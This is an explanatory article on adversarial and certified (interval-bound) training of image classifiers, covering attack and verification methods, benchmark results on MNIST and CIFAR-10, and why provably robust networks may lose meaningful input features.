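# Certified training and adversarial training: why provably robust networks may discard meaningful input features

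## Adversarial examples, certificates and the worst-case loss

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as a digit or an animal. Neural networks do this well, but a small, deliberate change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong class. Researchers have two main ways of training networks to resist such changes. Adversarial training trains the network on simulated attacks. Certified training lowers a mathematical bound on the damage any attack could do, so that researchers can then prove, for a particular image, that no small change will alter the answer.

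Such a proof does not show which parts of an image a network relies on. Two networks can both classify a handwritten 4 correctly, and provably continue to do so under any pixel changes within a fixed limit, even if one uses the whole digit and the other only a fragment of one stroke. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) compared small networks trained in different ways and found roughly this kind of contrast, with certified training discarding some of the pixels a person would count as part of the object. How widely that finding applies, and what might cause it, depends on what a robustness proof establishes.

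### Margins, loss and an adversarial example

A network that classifies digits outputs ten numbers called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Robustness analysis uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival class. Each input has nine margins, one per rival, and the network classifies it correctly when all nine are positive.

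Training needs a smoother measure of error, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which one can write directly in terms of the margins z₁, z₂ and so on:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i} e^{-z_i}\Big)$$

With a single rival class, a margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05 and a margin of −1 gives about 1.31. Certified training relies on the fact that raising any margin lowers the loss.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives one for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet assigned.

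Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s with one weighted sum of all the pixels. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction moves the sum toward the wrong answer. The sum then shifts by ε times the number of pixels times the average absolute weight. A digit image has 784 pixels, so at ε = 0.25 the shift is 196 times the average absolute weight. In their test, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise of the same strength does far less because its changes mostly cancel out. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them.

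### The ball and the min-max problem

To defend against such changes one has to say which changes count. The common choice limits how far any one pixel may move. The limit is the radius ε, and all the images within it form the ℓ∞ ball around the original x:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\}$$

The ℓ∞ ball is shaped like a cube. For an image with two pixels it would be a square, and for a 784-pixel image of a digit it is a cube in 784 dimensions.

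Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the ball inside the training objective. Writing f for the network, θ for its adjustable parameters and y for the correct label, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the image in the ball with the highest loss, which is called the worst-case loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average worst-case loss over the data low. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no attack within the radius can succeed against it, including attacks not yet invented.

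The ball only roughly approximates the set of inputs that look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues called for more comprehensive notions of similarity. The objective also doesn't specify how the network should achieve low loss, so a network that uses the whole digit and one that uses a fragment can both score well on it.

### Why the worst case is hard to compute

Most networks in this literature are built from ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. With every neuron's on-off state fixed, the network is a linear function, and its worst point is easy to find. Doing this for every combination of states is hard because the number of combinations can double with each added neuron.

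Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the problem is already NP-complete with one layer. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), reports that approximation is also hard, since no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the true robust radius unless P = NP.

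These results concern the hardest networks, however. Some networks are much easier to verify, and certified training works by steering towards these.

### A lower bound, an upper bound and a toy network

Since the exact worst-case loss is out of reach during training, both families of methods replace it with something cheaper. An attack finds one bad image x_adv in the ball. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum over the ball, so it is a lower bound. A verifier, meaning an algorithm that tries to prove that no image in the ball changes the prediction, works from the other side. It computes for each margin a number that the margin never falls below. Putting those numbers, written z̲, into the loss formula gives a value that the true loss never exceeds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the two bounds, which together read

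$$L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\le\; L(\underline{z})$$

or, in words, attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verifier's bound. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, usually with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), and the original form of certified training minimises the right-hand side. The right-hand side can be too high even when the verifier finds the exact minimum of every margin, because different rivals may come closest at different images in the ball and no single image achieves all the minima at once.

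A toy case shows how far apart the three quantities can lie. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by an amount t between −1 and 1, and the margin over the only rival class is

z = 0.5 + max(0, t) − t.

For positive t the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.5, and for negative t the margin is larger. The network is therefore robust, and its worst-case loss is 0.47. An attack that stops early at t = −0.2 finds a margin of 0.7 and a loss of 0.40. A crude verifier bounds each term separately. Since max(0, t) is at least 0 and −t is at least −1, it concludes that the margin is at least −0.5 and the loss at most 0.97. These bounds are valid, but they fail to certify a robust network because they ignore that both terms depend on the same t. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier that needs the least compute and the basis of most certified training, makes this simplification at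 every layer.

### What a verifier can and cannot tell

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the radius. A sound verifier is also complete if it refuses to certify an image only when such an example exists. An incomplete verifier may refuse either because the network is vulnerable there or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. The crude verifier above is sound but incomplete. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026) gives an example of an input that a loose verifier rejects and a tighter one certifies.

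**Failure to prove robustness is therefore no evidence of vulnerability** unless the verifier is complete and has run to the end.

Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. They take one neuron whose state is uncertain, split the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half, and bound each half separately. They split again wherever the bound is still negative. The toy network needs only one split. The margin is exactly 0.5 when t is above zero and 0.5 − t when t is below zero, so it is positive in both halves. A real network may need an enormous number of splits, so users set a time limit, and the verifier may return "undecided" instead of "proved" or "counterexample found".

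The annual competition for these tools builds this into its scoring. Under the rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample against the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, and 94 against NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

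Even without bugs in the verifier, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes digit classifiers with planted behaviour that depends on the machine's numerical precision. One scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and the leading verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks could run. Someone has to plant this behaviour deliberately, so it matters more when buying an untrusted network than when comparing training methods.

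### Two datasets and three accuracies

Most of the evidence about what certified networks rely on comes from two small image datasets, each with 10,000 test images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers use these datasets largely because verification takes so much computation. Banerjee and colleagues note that their method for interpreting proofs cannot yet handle networks for larger datasets such as ImageNet, because the verifiers cannot.

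On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 radii correspond to two and eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. MNIST tolerates much larger changes because nearly all its pixels are either ink or background. At a radius of 0.3, the background can rise to 0.3 and the ink can fall to 0.7, which leaves the digit legible. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust.

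Three scores summarise a network on such a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged images it classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the correct answer holds throughout the ball. The true robust accuracy, which usually can't be computed, is at most the adversarial accuracy, because attacks may miss adversarial examples, and at least the certified accuracy, because verifiers may fail to prove robustness that does hold.

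Adversarial accuracy can far exceed certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, tested a network trained with PGD on MNIST at radius 0.1. Its clean accuracy was 99.47%, its adversarial accuracy 98.97% and its certified accuracy about zero. A network of the same design trained with IBP scored 98.87%, 98.27% and 98.26% on the same measures. The first network's zero doesn't show that it is defenceless. The figure comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each, so it reflects the verifier's time limit at least as much as the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on networks designed to be certifiable, calls such a model "robust but not certifiable", though it remains unproved whether the first network is robust on 98.97% of images.

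Undecided cases make comparisons less certain, even among networks trained to be verifiable. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed networks trained on a mixture of attack loss and IBP loss to the 2026 competition. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each CIFAR-10 network, the certified share plus the undecided share is the highest robust accuracy it could have.

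| Network | Radius | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255 the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the verifier leaves enough images undecided that the wide network could still be the more robust one. At 8/255 the verifier decides nearly every image, and the two networks' ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap by less than half a point.

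## How adversarial training and certified training work, and what each costs

Training a network means repeating one routine many thousands of times. The trainer takes a small batch of images, computes the loss, works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adversarial and certified training change only the loss in this routine.

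### One step of adversarial training

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe how PGD looks for a point in the ball where the loss is high. The attack begins at a random point. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the same small step η in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, the attack puts it back at the limit, an operation called projection. It then repeats the step and the projection, typically five or ten times:

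$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here Π is the projection and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the altered image after k steps. The last one becomes the adversarial image x_adv. The trainer then treats x_adv as a fixed input and updates the weights as in ordinary training, with a learning rate γ that sets the size of the change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big)$$

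The effect of these steps can be worked out by hand on a small network that Mao and colleagues use in CTBENCH to explain interval bounds. The network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and computes y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Suppose y is the correct class's margin over the only other class and the original image is (0, 0), so the radius is 1.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.3, −0.1), where the margin is 1.8, and takes steps of 0.5. Raising either input lowers the margin, so the attack moves to (0.8, 0.4), where the margin is 0.8. The next step reaches (1.3, 0.9), which is outside the ball, so projection brings it back to (1, 0.9), where the margin is 0.1. One more step ends at the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. No other point in the ball has a higher loss.

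The same attack fails if it starts at (−0.5, −0.2). The inputs there sum to a negative number, so the ReLU neuron is off and the margin is 2 at every nearby point. The gradient is zero, so the attack never moves, and the trainer records a loss of 0.13. Half of all random starts land on this flat side. In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues run each attack from three random starts, which would cut the failure rate on this toy network to one in eight.

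The network computes b − ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂)), with b = 2 and w = 1. One training update at the corner (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1 raises b to 2.05 and lowers w to 0.9, which raises the worst margin in the ball from 0 to 0.25. Ordinary training on the unaltered image (0, 0) would leave w unchanged, because the inputs sum to zero, and would raise the worst margin by only about 0.01.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack it uses. PGD needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network for every step, so researchers have tried using a single step of size ε from the original image, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. About halfway through training, its accuracy under multi-step attacks dropped suddenly to nearly zero, while its accuracy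 under the single-step attack jumped. At 24/255, this collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, came by the third pass over the training data. Multi-step attacks largely avoid it, but the number of steps still affects accuracy. On a seven-layer network at 8/255, training with five steps gave 37.32% adversarial accuracy and training with ten steps gave 40.14%.

### Interval bounds, layer by layer

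Interval bound propagation replaces the search with arithmetic on ranges. Each pixel starts as the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε, and IBP pushes these intervals through the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write out the rules using the centre c of each interval and its half-width r. An affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, changes them to

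$$c' = W c + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. The absolute values appear because the lowest possible output puts each input at whichever end of its interval pulls the output down, and the highest possible output does the reverse. A ReLU neuron never decreases when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends, l = c − r and u = c + r:

$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u)$$

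The next affine layer takes the midpoint and half-width of the new interval, and so on to the output.

On the toy network, the sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 0 and half-width 2, which gives the interval [−2, 2]. The ReLU turns it into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so IBP proves that y is never below 0. PGD found this exact minimum at the corner, so the attack loss, the worst-case loss and the IBP loss are all 0.69, and IBP training would change b and w in the same way as adversarial training did. The two methods differ only where the interval bound is loose. For the margin 0.5 + max(0, t) − t in the previous section, for example, IBP training would keep changing the weights in response to an attack that does not exist.

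For a network with several classes, the trainer needs a lower bound z̲ on every margin. Subtracting the highest value of the rival's logit from the lowest value of the correct logit gives such a bound, but it can be much lower than necessary. Suppose the correct logit is 3h and the rival's is h, where IBP has confined the neuron h to the interval from 1 to 3. Bounding the logits separately gives 3 − 3 = 0, but the margin is 2h, which is at least 2. De Palma and colleagues get a tighter bound by merging the subtraction into the network's last affine layer before applying the interval rules. The IBP loss is the usual loss formula with the lower bounds in place of the margins. In this example it would be 0.69 with separate bounds and 0.13 with the merged layer.

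Computing an IBP loss takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, one with the weights and one with their absolute values. The difficulty is that the intervals can widen rapidly with depth. Each affine layer multiplies their half-widths by |W|, in which positive and negative weights no longer cancel, and ReLU neurons narrow the intervals only where they cut off negative values. If every layer tripled the half-width, 7 layers would multiply it by about 2,200 and 18 layers by nearly 400 million. De Palma and colleagues measured a similar effect before any training, when the IBP loss of their 18-layer network was more than ten billion times that of their five- and seven-layer networks.

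This is why practitioners use fairly shallow networks for IBP. They also shrink the initial weights, add a penalty that keeps the bounds from growing, and raise the radius from zero to its target over many passes through the data. Kaulen and colleagues note that the earliest version of IBP training needed hundreds of these ramp-up passes. It also blended the IBP loss with the ordinary loss on clean images, using a weight κ that fell from 1 to 0 as the radius grew. Later work mostly dropped κ, though Kaulen and colleagues' tests give reason to doubt that choice.

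### What CROWN-IBP adds

CROWN-IBP recovers some of the connections between terms that IBP ignores. It first runs IBP to find limits l and u for the input t of each neuron inside the network. Where l is negative and u positive, the neuron could be on or off, and CROWN-IBP encloses its output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \max(0, t) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

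Because straight lines can be added and cancelled, the method can trace them from the output back to the pixels and compute a bound there. On the margin 0.5 + max(0, t) − t, replacing max(0, t) with the lower line αt gives 0.5 − (1 − α)t, which is at least α − 0.5 over the ball. When α = 1, the terms in t cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5, the true minimum, but when α = 0 it is −0.5, no better than IBP. The method's gain over IBP therefore depends on the slope it picks for each neuron.

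CROWN-IBP uses these lines only to bound the final output, since using them for every layer would take too much computation during training. A training step still takes about four times as long as an ordinary one, compared with about twice as long for IBP. The version that Mao and colleagues tested also uses loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding the margin for each rival class.

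Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds has often produced worse results than training with plain IBP. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss, which is hard to minimise with tighter bounds because it jumps or changes sharply as the network's weights change. A finding by Kaulen and colleagues fits this explanation. CROWN-IBP training usually relies less on CROWN-IBP bounds and more on plain IBP bounds as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, keeping a substantial share of the tighter bounds to the end gave the best results at 2/255, but at 8/255 it was essential to reduce that share almost to zero.

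### How CTBench compares the methods

Until recently, comparisons of these methods were hard to trust. Researchers copied competing methods' scores from papers that had used different verifiers and time limits, and they tuned older methods less than their own. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to compare the methods under the same conditions. They used every method to train the same network, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers and more than ten million parameters. They also tuned the training settings for each method and fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current batch.

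Certification runs IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier, in order of increasing compute. MN-BAB checks only the images that the first two fail to prove robust, for up to 1,000 seconds each.

Better tuning raised the certified accuracy of older methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP rose from the 52.85% reported in the literature to 55.99%. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues could partly separate the effect of the settings from that of their code. Earlier work had reported 93.10% certified accuracy, and their code reached 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% with new ones, so most of the gain came from the settings. The improved baselines greatly reduced the lead that newer methods had claimed at large radii.

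The table shows results for two adversarial methods and two certified ones. EDAC (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) is a stronger form of adversarial training that uses an extra gradient step.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 94.29% | 93.90% |
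| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.77% | 32.59% |

Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines multi-step gradient attacks with random search. For the certified networks they used PGD together with the attack built into MN-BAB, which is slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks. If this difference biases the comparison, it does so against IBP.

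Small gaps in the table mean little, because results vary with the random seed. Over three seeds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP averaged 55.32% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, so the 55.99% in the table comes from a better-than-average run.

### What certified training costs in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the same network with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of unaltered test images correctly. PGD training at 2/255 lowers this accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and IBP training lowers it by almost 24. At 8/255 the losses are about 13 and 43 points, and the IBP network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered images. Mao and colleagues link such losses to the strong constraints that IBP training puts on a network, which show up in inactive neurons and tight interval bounds. On MNIST at 0.3 the loss is under one percentage point, although the IBP network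 still makes about two and a half times as many errors on clean digits as the PGD network.

Some images seem to be hard for certified training methods in general. Mao and colleagues took six networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each from a different certified training method, and counted how many were provably robust on each of the 10,000 test images. None of the six was provably robust on 5,206 of the images, and all six were on 2,268. If the networks had failed independently, those counts would have been about 766 and 18.

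Certified training makes networks easier and faster to verify. For the IBP network at 2/255, the verifier that needs the least compute proves robustness on 54.22% of test images, and the full procedure adds less than two percentage points. This is partly because only about 1% of the IBP network's neurons switch on or off within the perturbation ball, and branch and bound has to split on these neurons. On MNIST at 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many such neurons in the IBP network as in the EDAC network.

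IBP also takes less time to train. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on a single graphics card, training took about 3 hours with IBP, 6 with CROWN-IBP, 18 with PGD and 36 with EDAC. Verifying the IBP network took about another 5 hours. At 2/255, verification took about 36 hours, more than ten times as long as training.

Outside the ball, neither kind of training is better in general. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on digits corrupted in 15 ways that the networks had not seen in training and that left the digits recognisable. Certified training did better on images reduced to their edges, and adversarial training did better on images with stripes. Both did badly when the whole image was brightened, which shifts every pixel in the same direction by more than the training radius.

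### What "about zero certified" rests on

Each ≈0 entry in the table, like the zero for MNIST at 0.1, is based on ten test images that MN-BAB failed to verify within the time limit. This is weak evidence that the true figure is near zero. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all test images would still fail on all ten of a random sample about one time in eighteen. Stopping at ten is reasonable, though, because each image may take the full time limit, and verifying all the images that the PGD network gets right at 2/255 could take about 100 days.

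De Palma offers a firmer check. He trained networks of the same seven-layer type with ten-step PGD, then ran a different branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images of each dataset, with up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved robustness for six images (1.2%) at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The claim of almost no certified accuracy therefore holds up on CIFAR-10.

At very small radii, adversarial training can still leave a modest part of a network's robustness provable. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, De Palma's verifier proved robustness at a radius of 1/255 on 17.4% of the 500 images for a PGD-trained network. Mao and colleagues report ≈0 for the same dataset and radius. They used a different network, so both results could be right. Chance could also explain the gap, because a network with a share of 17.4% would produce ten failures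 in a row about 15% of the time.

### Does certified training always resist attacks less well?

Provable robustness comes at the expense of resistance to actual attacks in some settings but not others, although researchers commonly assume that it does in general. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP trails PGD by 16 points under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's adversarial accuracy is 94.30% and PGD's is 93.83%. The PGD figure is an upper bound on that network's true robust accuracy, and the IBP network's certified accuracy of 93.80% is a lower bound on its own, so IBP's true robust accuracy is at most 0.03 points lower. EDAC does better than both under attack, at 95.02%.

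The near-tie at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 35.93% and IBP at 35.48%, is less convincing because other researchers have obtained much better results from PGD on the same type of network. De Palma measured 41.62% under AutoAttack, and De Palma and colleagues averaged 40.14% over five runs, so CTBENCH's PGD result is probably low for this radius. The best IBP score is about six points below the best PGD score and seven below EDAC's 42.48%.

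De Palma and colleagues also tested larger radii, where the ranking of the methods changes. They trained seven-layer networks on a long schedule and averaged the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Dataset and radius | Ten-step PGD | IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.14% | 29.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 21.13% | 21.72% |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 15.14% | 16.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255 | 6.15% | 3.78% |

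At 16/255 the confidence intervals overlap, so the result is best treated as a tie. At 24/255 IBP has a real advantage, since interval bounds alone certify 16.56% of the images, more than the PGD network classifies correctly under attack. These are still poor classifiers, when always predicting the same class would give 10% clean, adversarial and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, PGD keeps its lead even at 24/255.

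De Palma and colleagues recount conflicting earlier findings. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that IBP could resist attacks better than adversarial training on MNIST at large radii and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, given shallow networks and long training. De Bartolomeis and colleagues concluded in 2023 that certified training was generally worse. That does not always hold, but the exceptions come from easy datasets, large radii and fairly shallow networks. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, a user who cares only about known attacks has little reason to choose IBP.

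### The trouble with one tuned point

CTBENCH made comparisons between methods fairer, but it still gives each method a single clean score and a single certified score. Kaulen and colleagues object to this because clean and certified accuracy trade off against each other, and settings such as the training radius or κ shift the balance. Choosing one configuration per method therefore means deciding, perhaps without saying so, how much clean accuracy to give up for a point of certified accuracy. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, other authors have tuned for the sum of the two scores, and most do not report what they tuned for.

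Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other does at least as well on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. To find each method's front, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each, varying all the important settings together. A verifier that needs little compute scored every trial, and the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN then checked representative configurations from the front. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one point on the front has 71.40% clean and 55.54% certified accuracy, and another has 69.18% and 55.99%. A researcher who tuned only for certified accuracy would report the second, making IBP's clean accuracy look about two points lower than it needs to be.

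The searches showed that the older methods had more to give. The largest change was for CROWN-IBP at 2/255:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Method | CTBENCH, clean / certified | Retuned, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |

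Part of the CROWN-IBP gain comes from dropping loss fusion rather than from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10 without it after finding that this generally worked better. κ was among the most influential settings for both methods, and the best IBP configurations gave the clean loss more weight for longer than in earlier work. Provable robustness still lowers clean accuracy after these changes, though by less. Even the retuned CROWN-IBP network at 2/255 is about 12 points less accurate on clean images than the PGD network in CTBENCH. On MNIST at 0.3 the searches brought almost no improvement, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit there.

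Their second complaint, which applies to almost every result in this literature, including CTBENCH's, is that researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test images they report results on. Kaulen and colleagues followed this custom in their main experiments so that others could compare results, then repeated the searches on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every front from this cleaner procedure lay strictly below the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all of them did. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop, but published accuracies for certified training are probably still too high. It is hard to say how much this affects the comparison with PGD, since CTBENCH tuned its adversarial baselines too.

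A fairer evaluation doesn't have to take longer, at least in the verification stage. For one method at 2/255, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

### Results from 2026

The best certified networks of 2026 learn from adversarially trained ones. De Palma trains a network with PGD, then uses it as the teacher for a second network of the same design. The student learns to match the teacher's values in the layer before the output, while a loss that combines attacks with interval bounds keeps it verifiable. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these students averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy. On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 64.4% of them for one student and 1.2% for its teacher, so the student did not need a verifiable teacher.

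In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead train the student on attacked images to match the teacher's output probabilities for the clean versions, while a separate IBP loss keeps the bounds tight. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over copying the inner layer.

Progress has been much slower at the larger radius, 8/255. De Palma's students average 55.18% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost seven points above the IBP network in CTBENCH. But their certified accuracy of 35.05% is slightly below that of CTBENCH's IBP network (35.28%) and the retuned IBP of Kaulen and colleagues (35.35%). De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius, where networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change do better.

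## Meaningful, robust and spurious features

The large loss of clean accuracy under IBP training suggests that the network has stopped using image features that used to help it. This might be an improvement if the network now ignores a faint pattern that no person can see, but it probably isn't if the network ignores half of a handwritten digit.

In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that can be expressed as a number, such as how furry an animal looks or how dark the left side of a digit is. A feature is predictive if it predicts the label in a given dataset, robust if no change within the perturbation radius alters it enough to matter, and meaningful if a person would use it to recognise the class. The main strokes of a digit have all three properties, but each property can also occur without the other two.

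Researchers can create a feature that is predictive but neither robust nor meaningful by adding to every image an invisibly faint signal that depends on the label. A network can classify by that signal alone, but an attacker can reverse it, and no person would look for it. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) provides an example of a feature that is only robust. Each image in its BlockMNIST dataset pairs a handwritten 0 or 1 with a square patch of horizontal lines. The patch is plainly visible and no small change could remove it, but it appears in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. The tail of a Q, drawn very faintly in a test image, would be only meaningful if the dataset contained no Qs. A person would use the tail to identify the letter, but an attacker could erase it, and no label in the dataset depends on it.

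A spurious feature predicts the label without being meaningful. The planted signal is a fragile one, but others, such as a green background behind most pictures of frogs, may be quite robust.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used a simple model to explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

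Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One weak number predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong number. But an attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can move the mean of the average to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong about 99.9% of the time. A shift of that size can't change the sign of the strong number, which is +1 or −1.

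Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time on clean data is right at most 19% of the time under attack. The proof compares two cases that look the same to the classifier. In the first, a clean example of class +1 has a wrong strong number, so the strong number points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. In the second, an example of class −1 has a correct strong number, which also points to −1, and the attacker has made the weak numbers point to +1. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The factor of 19 is the ratio of examples whose strong number is right (95%) to those whose strong number is wrong (5%).

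On this account, a network that loses clean accuracy through robust training may have stopped using useful but fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data with a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that correlate weakly with the label, while adversarial training put none on them. The theorem, however, depends on the strong feature being imperfect. A later paper by much the same group describes data with fragile features for which a classifier with perfect accuracy and robustness exists, although ordinary training doesn't find it.

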